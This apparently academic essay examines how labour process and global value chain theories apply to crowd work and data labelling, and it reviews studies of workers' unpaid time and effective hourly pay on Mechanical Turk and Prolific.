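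### Black boxes and hidden abodes

Many writers on platforms say that software has made management a "black box", a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't. Moore and Joyce (2020), in *Black box or hidden abode?*, trace the metaphor to 1950s cybernetics and think it misleads when applied to work. They prefer Marx's phrase "the hidden abode of production", which refers to the place behind the factory gate. It is out of sight of the market where employers and workers agree terms, but an investigator can enter it.

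Their main reason is that employment is an exchange of effort for pay. An employer needs more than obedience, so workers always have something to withhold, and they generally know how much work they have done and how much they have been paid. Bosses also treated workers unfairly without giving reasons long before algorithms managed them. In the 1990s, researchers made similar claims about call centres, describing them as an "electronic panopticon" where constant observation made resistance impossible, but later studies found plenty of resistance.

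Moore and Joyce also propose a model of their own, the platform management model. It is a list of practices from which platforms choose, including algorithmic allocation of work, digital monitoring, customer ratings, self-employed status and commission of usually 10 to 30%. The model accommodates variety better than Gandini's four functions, since no platform has to use every practice. This flexibility also makes it weaker as a theory, because the list can describe almost any platform without showing which practices matter most.

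The evidence of resistance in their article comes mostly from outside crowd work. One of their better cases is a British car plant where managers fitted forklift trucks with devices that recorded every pickup and delivery. Drivers and shop stewards learned to use the records, showed that staff cuts were delaying parts for the production line, and got managers to take on more drivers. But these workers had a union and a shared workplace, which people who label pictures at home in different countries lack. The case shows that workers can use monitoring data against managers, but not that crowd workers are in a position to do so.

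The nearest equivalent on Mechanical Turk was Turkopticon, a browser add-on that Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created in 2008. Workers used it to rate requesters on pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication, and the ratings appeared beside the requester's name on Amazon's pages. Ellmer counted about 28,600 downloads, at a time when estimates of active workers ranged from about 15,000 to 43,000. The number of downloads may differ from the number of users, but it suggests that some workers cooperated despite their isolation.

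The black box metaphor describes a real problem for an individual worker, who may know exactly what she earned but not why an answer was rejected or why tasks have stopped appearing. Moore and Joyce accept that algorithms obscure some daily decisions, and they object to an "uncritical" use of the metaphor. They are right that the basic bargain is visible, but that doesn't much help a worker trying to appeal against a decision that nobody will explain.

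### Subsumption and the cash nexus

Researchers often describe platform work as a triangle of worker, client and platform. Joyce (2020), in *Rediscovering the cash nexus, again*, objects that this description has no theory behind it. He lists more than a dozen sets of names that writers have used for the three corners. The arrangement is also not new. In the "butty" system of nineteenth-century British coalmining, a middleman took a contract from the mine owner and hired the miners himself. Above all, the triangle makes the parties look equal, when one is often a large company that intends to profit from the people at another corner.

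Joyce replaces the triangle with Marx's scale of subsumption, which does not depend on an employment contract. He puts Uber under formal subsumption, because drivers who used to work independently or for small firms now do much the same work under the domination of a large company. He puts the freelance site Upwork among the transitional forms. A designer there works much as before, but Upwork supplies what Marx called "the conditions of labour", in this case access to clients around the world, and takes a surplus in return. He concedes that sites like Upwork retain some genuine triangularity.

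Microtasks fit awkwardly on Marx's scale from formal to real subsumption. On paper, the worker resembles his home producer, which suggests a transitional form. But someone else has split the job into fragments, built the screen she works on and set the time allowed, all of which are signs of real subsumption. Marx's scale assumes that capital first takes command of workers and then changes their methods. On Mechanical Turk, requesters could change the methods without fully taking command of the workers. A critic could cite this as evidence of control without having to show that the worker is an employee in disguise.

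Joyce's other concept is the "cash nexus", a relation between people that consists only of payment. He argues that researchers have been so interested in algorithms that they have neglected pay as a means of control, even though most platforms pay by the piece and there is a large older literature on piecework. He says that a company needs work from its workers above all, and that pay brings them back the next day. A platform that offers no pension, training or promotion has nothing else to keep them working when the pay disappoints. One should therefore expect workers to direct disputes over pay at the platform.

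Joyce offers some evidence for this, citing research on freelancers who directed their discontent at the platform even when individual clients had treated them badly. But he then takes protest as "clear evidence" that the relation between platform and worker is one of capital to labour. This does not follow, since farmers also protest about supermarkets' prices, and supermarkets do not employ them. On Mechanical Turk, workers built Turkopticon to rate requesters, which suggests that much of their anger was about clients, although they also ran campaigns to shame Amazon.

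In *Platformization as subsumption*, Oppegaard (2023) applied Joyce's argument to taxi platforms in Oslo and welcomed it as a reminder that the primary relation is between capital and labour. Others accept this but deny that the relation is one of formal subsumption.

### Surplus, rent or unpaid time

That denial is part of a dispute about what platforms take from workers. In an invented example, a requester pays a worker $3 for tasks that take her an hour, and pays Amazon a 20% fee of 60 cents. After other costs, her answers are worth $5 to the requester. She also spent twenty minutes finding the tasks.

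On Joyce's view, capital takes a surplus from the worker's labour, here $2. The requester keeps $1.40 of it, and Amazon gets 60 cents for supplying the conditions of labour. Zanghelini and colleagues reply that platforms like Uber are parasitic because they take part of the driver's income in circulation, Marx's term for buying and selling as opposed to production. They argue that a platform can do this because it owns the technical infrastructure. This ownership also gives it extensive control over drivers, but they find neither formal nor real subsumption. If the same argument applied to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's 60 cents would be a rent or toll for access to clients.

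"Toll" is a good description of Amazon's share. Howcroft and Bergvall-Kåreborn gave the fee as 10% in 2014, and Gandini put it at 20 to 45% a few years later. Amazon could raise the fee that much without changing how anyone labels a picture. Whether the money came from workers is less clear, since Amazon charged the fee to requesters. If the fee had been lower, requesters might have paid more for each task, but they seem more likely to have kept the difference when many people were competing for the work.

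But rent does not account for the requester's $1.40, which is the larger part of the surplus. It does not fit Scale AI very well either, because the company's gross margin is the gap between what it pays for labelling and what clients pay for the finished data. If the requester is a university psychologist running a survey, nobody sells the result, and Amazon may be the only one to make a profit. Much of the disagreement comes from treating all platforms as one kind of business, usually one like Uber.

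Cini (2023), in *How algorithms are reshaping the exploitation of labour-power*, argues that "invisibilization", the capture of working time that nobody recognises as work, is a third form of surplus extraction alongside absolute and relative surplus value. Crowd workers search for jobs, take qualifying tests, write to clients and do extra tasks to protect their ratings. Cini counts these activities as part of the labour process because workers cannot get paid work without them. He adds that platforms benefit even from people who are only waiting for work, because a large pool of available workers attracts requesters and their fees.

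Cini's formula for the rate of surplus value contradicts his claim that the rate rises towards infinity as more activities go unpaid. He replaces necessary labour, the denominator in Marx's formula, with unpaid labour, so the rate falls as unpaid labour grows. If surplus labour stays at four hours, for example, an increase from one to two hours of unpaid labour halves the rate from 400% to 200%. He presumably means that the recognised, paid part of the day shrinks towards zero, which would make the rate rise as he says.

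Leaving waiting time unpaid raises the rate of surplus value, which is the amount the employer keeps divided by the amount it pays the worker. Suppose a labeller adds $24 of value in eight hours at $1.50 an hour, and must also wait two hours a day for tasks. A vendor that paid for all ten hours would pay her $15 and keep $9, a rate of 60%. A platform owner who pays only for the labelling pays her $12 and keeps $12, a rate of 100%, although she labels the same number of photographs.

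It is doubtful that this is a third form of surplus value. Waiting produces no labels, so on the usual reading of Marx it adds no value. It moves a cost from the company to the worker, which has the same effect on her as a cut in hourly pay. Marxists in the dependency tradition, who study how richer countries drain wealth from poorer ones, already call pay below what workers need to live on "super-exploitation". Cini says he means something different, but he does not always distinguish the two in his examples. One example is workers who lower their rates to win a first review, which is low pay rather than unpaid time. This example also fits bidding sites like Upwork better than Mechanical Turk, where requesters set the price.

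His strongest example is in a footnote, where he observes that requesters on Mechanical Turk could refuse to pay for submitted work. Rejected work, unlike time spent waiting, still gives the requester an answer. If that answer is good, the work can be called unpaid labour without any special theory.

Van Doorn and Badger (2020), in *Platform Capitalism's Hidden Abode*, argue that gig work produces value twice, once through the service and again through data about it, which companies can use and investors can speculate on. They add that workers must supply these data and are not paid for doing so. The argument needs some adjustment for data work, because a courier's location record is a by-product of delivering a meal, whereas an annotator's labels are what the client is buying. Only data about how the annotator works, such as her speed and errors, would be a second product.

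These accounts lead to different expectations:

| What is taken | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surplus from paid work | Pressure on pace, accuracy and the price of each task | Profits that do not depend on how people work |
| A fee or rent for access | Higher fees where it is hard to leave, and attempts to deal directly | Profits that depend on directing the work |
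| Unpaid working time | Long searching and waiting even where tasks pay well | Companies that pay for idle time or work to reduce it |
| Data about the work | Companies recording more than they need to assign and check tasks | Records with no later use or buyer |

The rent and surplus accounts are not mutually exclusive. Gandini notes that freelancers often try to take clients off the platform to avoid its fee, as one would expect if the fee is a rent. The accuracy targets at managed vendors fit the surplus account. The two accounts differ more sharply in their remedies than in their theory. A cap on fees or a worker-owned platform would deal with rent, but would not by itself raise the price of a task or reduce the time workers spend looking for one.

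### Unpaid users, and whether to stop talking about exploitation

The "digital labour" school, which Gandini rejects, applies the concept of exploitation much more widely. The early debate focused on unpaid social media users, who produce a "data commodity" that companies sell to advertisers. Fuchs and Sandoval (2014), in *Digital Workers of the World Unite!*, add everyone else whose labour digital media require. Their examples include an enslaved miner in Congo, a phone assembler in China and a freelance web designer, who work under very different conditions but all contribute to technology companies' profits.

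This broad definition has a political purpose, which is to help such people see a common interest. It also includes miners and assemblers, whom a study of platforms alone would miss. It is much less useful for explaining control, because someone who stops posting on Facebook loses no income, and no manager tells her how to write. Wright's definition of exploitation is also difficult to apply. It requires that the owners gain from users being worse off, which is hard to show when users get a service they want for free.

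The idea that consumers work by producing data remains popular. In *On the Modern Problems of The Great Transformation* (2026), Marshall argues that people produce a strategic resource whenever they hail a ride or shop online, and he calls data a "fourth fictitious commodity". The economic historian Karl Polanyi used the term for land, labour and money, which people trade although nobody made them for sale. But if every shopper is a worker in what Marshall calls a "distributed factory", the word "worker" no longer distinguishes shoppers from people who label images to pay the rent.

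Xia (2021), in *Rethinking digital labour*, wants researchers to move beyond what she calls the exploitation paradigm. She argues that a decade of studies has alternated between exploitation and workers' agency until the themes have become familiar and "even a little stale", and that the debate has centred too much on the West. The collection she introduces covers rural Chinese migrants who perform on the video platform Kuaishou, village e-commerce, Chinese engineers in the United States, and game developers in South Korea. Some of the Kuaishou performers improved their social position through their work, which a researcher looking only for exploitation might well overlook.

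This is a fair criticism of studies that assume exploitation and then find it. It applies less to labour process theory, which since Burawoy has treated workers' consent as something to explain, and which allows that an exploited worker may be better off for having the job. At least one of Xia's own cases also fits an account based on exploitation. The South Korean developers suffered physical and psychological pain from "crunch" schedules and later unionised, much as one would expect from the older theory. None of the four cases involves microtasks.

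## Global value chain theory and the place of labour in it

A supervisor in a labelling office can decide who does which task, but a client abroad often sets the price of the work, the deadline and the accuracy target. Labour process theory developed around an employer and its own workers, and it does not readily explain how one company directs work inside another. Global value chain analysis addresses this by tracing a product through the firms and countries that contribute to it and identifying which firm sets the terms for the others. Phillips (2016), in *Labour in Global Production*, cites a United Nations estimate that such chains carry about 80% of world trade. For years, though, researchers in this field wrote almost entirely about firms, and a group of labour process scholars has since tried to include workers in the analysis.

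### Lead firms and upgrading

In 1994 the American sociologist Gary Gereffi distinguished producer-driven from buyer-driven chains, a distinction that Barrientos, Gereffi and Rossi explain in *Economic and Social Upgrading in Global Production Networks* (2010). In a producer-driven chain, the lead firm is a large manufacturer, such as a carmaker, that controls production. In a buyer-driven chain, the lead firm is a retailer or brand, such as Walmart or Nike, that owns no factories but sets prices, specifications, process standards and delivery dates for the factories that supply it. An AI developer that buys labels from outside vendors resembles Nike in this respect, although it buys an input to its own product rather than finished goods.

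Humphrey and Schmitz (2001) argue in *Developing Country Firms in the World Economy* that buyers supervise suppliers this closely because they worry that a supplier will let them down. For example, a batch of data with badly labelled pedestrians could cost a self-driving company far more than it paid for the batch. Humphrey and Schmitz expected buyers to supervise less where outside bodies set and enforced credible standards.

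Suppliers usually want to move into better-paid activities, which the literature calls upgrading. It has four types, all possible in data work. A vendor achieves process upgrading when it gives its labellers software that drafts the outlines of objects in images, and product upgrading when it moves from drawing rectangles to marking three-dimensional laser scans. It would achieve functional upgrading by taking over the writing of instructions from the client, and chain upgrading by using its experience to enter a different industry, such as medical software.

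Functional upgrading may be the hardest kind of upgrading for a labelling vendor. In *Governance and upgrading*, Humphrey and Schmitz (2000) found that chains under a dominant buyer helped suppliers improve products and processes quickly but hindered them from moving into design and marketing. Upgrading is also risky. The Taiwanese computer maker Mitac tried to build its own brand, as its rival Acer did, but soon went back to manufacturing for other companies, where profits were lower but safer.

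### Five forms of governance

Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon proposed a finer classification in their 2005 article *The governance of global value chains*. They wanted to explain why some buyers simply shop around, while others supervise a supplier closely or do the work themselves. Their answer depends on three variables:

- Complexity is the amount of information and knowledge a supplier needs in order to fill the order.
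- Codifiability is how far the buyer can write this information down and pass it on without the two firms building a special relationship.
- Supplier capability is how well existing and potential suppliers can meet the requirements.

If each variable is either high or low, five of the combinations produce a form of governance:

| Form | Complexity | Codifiability | Supplier capability | How the firms deal with each other |
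| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market | Low | High | High | The buyer chooses largely on price, and either side can switch cheaply |
| Modular | High | High | High | The supplier meets a detailed specification by its own methods, and switching is still fairly easy |
| Relational | High | Low | High | The firms share knowledge that is hard to write down and come to depend on each other |
| Captive | High | High | Low | The buyer instructs and monitors a supplier that cannot easily leave |
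| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low | The buyer does the work inside its own organisation |

Gereffi and his co-authors dismissed two of the three other combinations because a simple order is unlikely to be hard to write down. In the third, the order is simple and clear but the supplier still can't fill it, so the supplier drops out of the chain. They expected explicit coordination and inequality of power between the firms to increase from market to hierarchy.

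In the earlier example, a company wants every cyclist outlined in 10,000 street photographs. The job is fairly complex, because the outlines must be exact and the rules must cover reflections and half-hidden riders. It is also fairly codifiable, because the company can put most of the rules into a manual with correctly labelled examples. The form of governance depends on the vendor. If the vendor has trained staff, its own software and a record of high accuracy, the link is modular. A new vendor that relies on the company for software, training and daily checks is captive, especially if it has no other large client. If the company only wanted to know whether each photograph contained a cyclist, it could post the question on an open platform, and the link would be close to a market.

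Suppose a developer wants doctors to judge a chatbot's answers about drug interactions. The work is complex and hard to codify, because two good doctors may disagree about whether an answer is too cautious. A vendor that can find suitable doctors and discuss disputed cases with the developer has a relational link to it. If no vendor can, the developer has to employ the doctors itself, which is hierarchy.

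"Supplier capability" is also ambiguous in the expert contract. The doctors have the medical knowledge and may work for several vendors, while the vendor's skill is in recruiting and checking them. A vendor can therefore look highly capable and still be easy to replace, if the same doctors would sign up with a rival.

The form can change during the contract. After a few months of disputed cases, the developer may have a long scoring guide that settles most of them. The work is then more codifiable, and the developer can send the guide to a cheaper vendor. Braverman described managers doing much the same to craft workers when they collected the workers' unwritten knowledge and turned it into rules. The two theories probably fit together best on this point, since codification can weaken both the vendor's position with the client and the worker's position with the vendor.

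However, the classification only covers links between firms. A modular contract lets the vendor choose its own methods, which may include timing workers' every click. Two companies can therefore have an arm's-length relation while the vendor very closely controls the people who do the work.

### Production networks

Global production network analysis, which researchers at Manchester developed in the early 2000s, examines how governments, unions, campaign groups and local institutions, as well as firms, affect production in a particular place. A study of a labelling office in Nairobi using this approach would cover Kenyan employment law and the local job market along with the client's contract.

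A researcher who followed only the orders from foreign brands to Cambodian garment factories would miss the government's part in setting wages and in suppressing workers' demand for more. *Global Value Chains or Global Poverty Chains?* (Selwyn, 2016) recounts that in December 2013 the government announced an increase in the minimum wage from $80 to $100 a month. Workers demonstrated for $160, and Human Rights Watch reported that gendarmes shot six people dead.

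Researchers disagree about how much the choice of framework matters. Taylor, Newsome and Rainnie (2013), in *'Putting Labour in its Place'*, prefer the production network approach to the value chain approach because it pays more attention to social relations and working conditions. Selwyn considers the differences relatively minor because he thinks both approaches are mainly concerned with how firms and regions develop.

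### Labour as a cost, and the attempt to bring it in

Barrientos and colleagues concede that early research in both traditions treated labour mainly as a factor of production, and often just counted the workers at each stage of a chain. A separate literature, much of it by campaign groups, documented poor conditions and missing rights. The early research could explain why a brand had moved its orders to another country, but neither literature explained well how that move led to poor conditions for the workers there.

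Taylor, Newsome and Rainnie also report Taylor's 2010 complaint that value chain analysis had never properly examined value. Researchers used the word in so many senses that it often meant nothing. Some critics wanted to replace these senses with Marx's concept of surplus value. One of them, Scott Fitzgerald, proposed starting from the labour process and working outwards to the wider economy.

Selwyn objects to the 2005 theory itself, which draws on transaction cost economics. That approach explains how firms organise themselves in terms of the costs of bargaining, checking and guarding against cheating. In the theory, buyers choose the form of governance that makes coordination cheapest. Selwyn points out that this leaves out the buyer's wish to keep more of the profit. For example, a developer may split a labelling job among four vendors because competition between them lowers the price,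 even though a single vendor would be easier to coordinate. The 2005 article does deal with unequal power, but only between firms.

The programme to join the two theories began with a session at the International Labour Process Conference in Stockholm in 2012. Taylor had studied call centres and Newsome retail supply chains, where a client's demands are hard to ignore. The special issue they edited with Rainnie covered several industries. In a study of the banana supply chain, Robinson and Rainbird argued that forces outside the workplace partly determine how managers control work inside it. Feuerstein used Friedman's distinction between direct control and responsible autonomy to study German companies that moved IT services abroad. Flecker, Haidinger and Schönauer examined how firms divide services into modules and codify the knowledge they require, which is similar to what happens in data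 work.

In 2015 Newsome, Taylor, Rainnie and Jennifer Bair edited a book, also called *Putting Labour in its Place*, that included chapters on call centres, logistics and digital entertainment. The programme is more a shared set of questions than a single theory, and the editors acknowledged that their contributors took different positions.

One of these questions is how far workers themselves shape the chain. Stewart and Garvey, in *Global value chains, organisations and industrial work*, argue that the way firms organise work results as much from workers' responses as from employers' decisions. Barnes, Lal Das and Pratap, in *Incorporating Labour Research into Studies of Global Value Chains*, take a similar view of India's car industry. Both claims are hard to apply to isolated crowd workers.

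### From the buyer's price to the worker's pace

Combining the theories produces a causal claim, each step of which needs its own evidence. A buyer sets a low price and a short deadline, which reduce the supplier's margin and make its workload uneven, and the supplier responds by changing its workers' pace, contracts or pay.

Phillips, drawing on the economists William Milberg and Deborah Winkler, describes value chains in which competition is unequal, with a few powerful firms at the top and many competing suppliers below. The buyers can threaten to go elsewhere, but the suppliers cannot. Selwyn cites Milberg's finding that import prices in several American industries fell by more than 40% between 1986 and 2006. This is weak evidence that buyers squeezed suppliers, because the industries included computers and telecommunications equipment, which became much cheaper to make in those years.

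For the second and third links, Selwyn uses a cost breakdown of a T-shirt that H&M sold in Germany for €4.95. H&M paid the factory in Bangladesh €1.35 per shirt. The factory spent 40 cents per shirt on cotton and only 2 or 3 cents on labour. One machinist earned €1.36 for a ten- to twelve-hour day, on a machine with a target of 250 shirts an hour. H&M made a net profit of about 60 cents per shirt.

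These figures show how little of the price reached the workers, but a simple price squeeze by H&M does not explain the low wages very well. Doubling every wage would have added at most 3 cents to the cost of each shirt, and the factory had 95 cents per shirt left after paying for the cotton. Unless other costs used up nearly all of that, the factory could have paid its workers more. Their weak bargaining position may have kept wages down at least as much as H&M's price did.

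Labour is likely to be a much larger part of the cost of labelling, so a lower price should affect workers more directly. Take the invented vendor that receives 7.5 cents a photograph after other costs and pays its labellers $1.50 an hour for 40 photographs. Suppose the client bargains the price down by 1.5 cents:

| The vendor's response | Photographs an hour | Income an hour after other costs | Pay an hour | Vendor keeps |
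| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the price cut | 40 | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Accept a smaller margin | 40 | $2.40 | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| Raise the pace | 50 | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cut pay | 40 | $2.40 | $0.90 | $1.50 |

The vendor could also reach 50 photographs an hour by paying for better software, without anyone working harder. The client's price thus limits the vendor's options, but which one it chooses depends on the law, whether the workers have a union, and how easily they could find other jobs. There is also still a gap between the labour an employer buys and the effort it gets, so ordering people to label 50 photographs an hour may simply produce worse outlines.

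Deadlines mainly affect workers' contracts. A client that sends 10,000 photographs one week and none the next gives the vendor a reason not to pay people for the empty week. Barrientos and colleagues describe how many farms and factories with this problem employ some regular workers to protect quality and add temporary or agency workers for flexibility, often side by side on the same tasks. Phillips adds that suppliers also outsource to smaller firms and home workers, which cuts costs and puts the work out of inspectors' sight.

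A good test would compare vendors over time. If the causal claim is right, pace, contracts or pay should get worse at a vendor soon after its client cuts the price, but not in the same way at similar vendors whose prices stayed the same. Low pay at the end of a chain is not enough to support the claim, because pay may be just as low in local firms with no foreign client.

### Is low productivity the explanation?

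Development institutions often explain low wages by low productivity. Selwyn rejects this and presents figures in which Mexican car workers appear twice as productive as American ones. But his measure is value added divided by wages, which rises automatically when wages fall. By the usual measure, value added per worker, the Americans were more productive, at about $232,000 a year against $102,000 for the Mexicans.

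His data do support the more modest conclusion that productivity alone does not explain the wage gap, since the Mexican workers added about 44% as much value as the Americans but received only about 22% of the pay. Value added also depends on prices, which a powerful buyer influences. When the invented client cuts its price from 7.5 to 6 cents, the vendor's measured productivity falls by a fifth, although the labellers do the same work.

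### Social upgrading and Selwyn's objection

Barrientos and colleagues call an improvement in workers' conditions and rights "social upgrading" to distinguish it from suppliers' economic upgrading. They divide it into measurable standards, such as wages and hours, and enabling rights, such as the freedom to organise and bargain collectively. Their framework draws on the International Labour Organization's Decent Work Agenda. They found no clear evidence that economic upgrading necessarily leads to social upgrading, and they thought a supplier might well improve its products while making jobs less secure.

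Selwyn welcomed the attention to workers but attacked the concept of social upgrading in *Social upgrading and labour in global production networks* (2013). He called it an "elite comprehension" of the relations between capital, the state and labour. In his view, it rests on denying that capital exploits labour, so it cannot fully explain why bad work exists. It also relies on firms, governments and international organisations to deliver improvements. His alternative starts from Marx's account of the labour process and treats improvements as something workers win. He drew on export fruit farming in north-east Brazil to support this view.

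The criticism is partly unfair, since Barrientos and colleagues include collective bargaining among the enabling rights and say that standards often result from bargaining. But Selwyn is right that social upgrading and exploitation are different things, and both can increase at once. Suppose the invented vendor moves its labellers to more valuable work, so that each adds $5 of value an hour instead of $3, and raises their hourly pay from $1.50 to $2. Their pay has risen by a third, which counts as social upgrading. But the vendor's surplus from each hour of labour has doubled from $1.50 to $3, and the rate of surplus value has risen from 100% to 150%.

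Selwyn later went further and proposed the name "global poverty chains". He cites the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, which put the legal minimum wage at 19% of a living wage in Bangladesh and 21% in Cambodia. By that standard, garment workers could be employed and still be very poor. Phillips calls this condition "adverse incorporation", in which people stay poor because of the terms on which they are included in the economy. Selwyn makes the stronger claim that the jobs "generate" poverty. Supporting it requires knowing what the same people would have earned otherwise, which living-wage figures don't provide.

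### Platforms as value networks

Most global value chain theory assumes that suppliers have premises and employees. Grabher and van Tuijl (2020) argue in *Uber Production* that platforms change a company's basic decision from whether to make or buy something to whether to employ people or "enable" them to work.

In *Driving the digital value network*, Howson, Ferrari and colleagues (2022) adapted chain and network analysis to platforms, using research on platform workers in 54 countries. They define a digital value network as a set of platform operations that produce value and distribute it between territories on the basis of labour transactions. Platforms act as the lead firms, coordinating production while leaving others to own the equipment and bear the costs. They accumulate data and other non-monetary value as well as money, and they concentrate power globally.

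The model suits a ride-hailing company better than much of data work. On Mechanical Turk, requesters did most of what a lead firm does. Scale AI directs the contractors on its own platform, but it also supplies the developer that buys the labels. That developer may be the lead firm, and researchers who look only at the platform would miss it.

The more distinctive claim, made by Howson, Ferrari and Graham in *Digital Arbitrage* (2022), is that unpaid labour and wage theft on these platforms are a key mechanism for capturing value and "not an aberration". Suppose an American requester pays a worker in Kenya $3 for an hour of tasks that took her another twenty minutes to find. She has earned $2.25 an hour. If the requester had also paid her $3 an hour for the search, another dollar would have gone to Kenya. Across millions of tasks, they argue, clients and platforms in richer countries gain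 from the unpaid time of workers in poorer countries.

It is hard to call this a transfer of value out of Kenya, because the only money that crossed the border in the example went into the country. The claim needs a standard for what the work was worth, such as Marx's theory of value or the price the work would fetch if workers had more bargaining power. Unpaid time spent searching for tasks does not prove a loss either, since the price of a task might already allow for it. Rani, an economist at the International Labour Organization, notes that self-employed people traditionally build unpaid time into their prices, but that competition on platforms makes this difficult. The claim would be much weaker if crowd workers, counting all their hours, earned as much per hour as comparable workers who are paid while they wait.

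Evidence that unpaid time has little to do with where people live would weaken the claim that platforms extract it along territorial lines. According to Rani, platform freelancers average eight unpaid hours a week, about 28% of their working time, and the figure is higher in developing countries. This supports a territorial pattern, although less experienced workers may also search for longer wherever they are. An article in Social Europe describes unpaid labour as systemic on platforms within Europe too, under different national rules. If the share were the same everywhere, platforms would still be taking unpaid time from workers, but not in a specifically territorial way. More value might then leave poorer countries simply because more of the workers live there.

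The location of clients and owners also matters. The Tony Blair Institute's *Making It Work* reports that India supplied 25% of online platform labour in March 2022 but accounted for only about 3% of global platform revenue in 2019–2020. These figures come from different years, may cover different platforms, and don't measure unpaid time. Phillips also warns that lead firms and consumers are no longer mainly in North America and Europe. When an Indian developer buys labels from Indian workers through an Indian platform, unpaid searching may make the developer richer without transferring value between countries.

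Calling unpaid labour a "mechanism" implies that platforms profit from it. Workers might instead spend a long time searching for tasks because too many people are competing for too few of them, which would happen on almost any open site. If a platform shortened its workers' searches and kept its profits, that would be good evidence for this second explanation.

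## Platform records and experiments on pay and employer power

Microtasks are listed with a price, but a crowd worker's hourly earnings also depend on how long she works, including unpaid time. People remember their working time poorly, so several research teams have recorded workers' on-screen activity instead of asking them. Others have varied pay at random to see how workers responded. Most of the records were made between 2014 and 2021 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon has since closed. The newer experiments took place on Prolific, a platform where researchers post short paid studies.

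### Counting all the hours

Effective hourly pay is the money a worker receives for accepted tasks, divided by all the time she spent getting it:

effective hourly pay = pay for accepted tasks ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A worker who does 60 tasks at five cents each in 40 minutes makes $3.00, an apparent rate of $4.50 an hour. If she also spent 20 minutes searching for the tasks, the rate falls to $3.00. If requesters then reject 10% of her answers, it falls to $2.70.

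A requester sees at most the 40 minutes, and often only guesses at that figure. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) describes one project that set a flat rate from the average time in a pilot and paid 168% more than it would have using the actual average. Another paid 16% less than the minimum wage it had aimed for. Prolific bases its pay recommendations on the median completion time, so with a flat fee the slower half of workers earn less than the recommended rate, even before counting time spent searching for tasks.

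### What the logs recorded

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used data from a browser plug-in that workers installed to see the hourly rates of tasks. The plug-in logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only 4.2% averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

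Many of these people hardly used the site. The median worker spent about six hours on tasks and earned $11.90 in all, but counts as much towards the median as someone who completed 107,432 tasks. Participation was also voluntary, and Hara and colleagues suspected that very experienced workers would not have bothered with the plug-in, which would make the figures too low.

The result also depends on what counts as working time. The simplest measure is the time from accepting a task to submitting it. But workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others from taking them, so the same minute could count several times. Hara and colleagues therefore also grouped overlapping tasks into clusters and counted each minute once. In a third version, they also counted gaps of less than a minute between tasks, since the worker was probably looking for the next task.

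| What counts as working time | Median across tasks or clusters | Median across workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From accepting to submitting, each task separately | $2.54 | $1.77 |
| Overlapping minutes counted once | $3.18 | $2.11 |
| The same, plus gaps of up to a minute | $1.77 | $1.99 |

Hara and colleagues wrote that median pay would rise from $1.77 to $3.18 if unpaid work were ignored. That overstates the effect on the typical worker, because the $3.18 is a median across clusters of tasks rather than workers. Counting the short gaps between tasks lowered the median worker's pay by only 12 cents, from $2.11 to $1.99. The median across clusters fell much more, partly because of how the tasks were grouped. Joining neighbouring tasks reduced 2.56 million clusters to 635,000, so a long run of tasks from one batch counted once instead of hundreds of times.

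Workers seemed to lose the most on tasks they accepted and then gave up on, for no pay. These made up 12.8% of the tasks but 45,778 of the 143,981 hours. Their share of the hours is probably too high, because the team removed the longest submitted tasks from the data but apparently kept the longest abandoned ones. Abandoned tasks lasted 28 seconds at the median but over six minutes on average. Some may also have sat in a queue while the worker did others, and counting overlapping minutes only once cuts total working time to 98,427 hours.

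The plug-in captured the outcome of only about 30% of tasks. Requesters rejected 0.6% of these, far below the 10% in the example above, so refused payment was probably a small part of unpaid time on Mechanical Turk. The threat of rejection may have mattered more, if workers gave up on tasks they thought might be rejected to protect their approval rates. The log records when a worker abandoned a task but not why, so it can't show whether this happened.

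Hara and colleagues could see only the gaps between tasks. For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), Toxtli, Suri and Savage built a plug-in that recorded which pages of the site a worker was using. They recruited 100 workers through a task on Mechanical Turk and mailing lists from earlier studies, and paid them $10 each. Forty-one were in the United States and 45 in India. The workers completed 40,903 tasks in one week.

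The plug-in counted time on a page only while the worker had it in view and was typing, scrolling or moving the mouse. Unpaid work included searching, watching requesters' profiles for new tasks, sending messages, checking earnings, and doing tasks that the worker returned or that ran out of time. Toxtli and colleagues left out breaks and time spent reading instructions because researchers disagree about whether these are part of paid work. They regarded their estimate as a lower bound.

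Median pay was $3.76 an hour for time on tasks and $2.83 when unpaid work was included. The median worker spent 33% of her time on unpaid work, which would cut an individual's hourly rate by a third, but median pay fell by only a quarter. Both figures can be right because the worker with the median unpaid share need not be the one with the median wage. A more serious problem is that the paper gives the median unpaid time as 33 minutes a day, but elsewhere reports medians of more than an hour and a half for groups that made up 92% of the workers. This inconsistency makes the exact unpaid share unconvincing, though the paper still shows convincingly that unpaid work lowers hourly pay.

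The national gap in unpaid time is much smaller in minutes than as a share of working time, which weakens the support for the claim that platforms take more unpaid time from workers in some countries than in others. American workers spent 23% of their time unpaid and Indian workers 45%, but this came to 27 and 35 minutes a day, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Indian share was higher mainly because workers there had only 42 minutes of paid work a day, compared with 88 for the Americans. The Indian workers seem to have been short of tasks more than slow to find them.

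Researchers still use plug-ins. *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024) describes a week of baseline logging in which workers received 50 cents a day for keeping the software installed. Such payments can attract people who would not otherwise want a wage tracker. They don't help researchers reach annotators in a vendor's office, who work on the company's computers and are missing from all these logs.

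Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, give newer but rougher figures for pay on Prolific. They surveyed 1,632 workers in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, and 1,377 of them also copied out their earnings from the platform's records. These workers earned an average of £22.01 in a week and reported working an average of 9.45 hours, which is about £2.30 an hour, well below Prolific's minimum rate of £6. However, hours varied greatly, and a few people reporting very long weeks can pull such an average down, so the typical worker may have earned more.

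### Why don't workers leave the worst payers?

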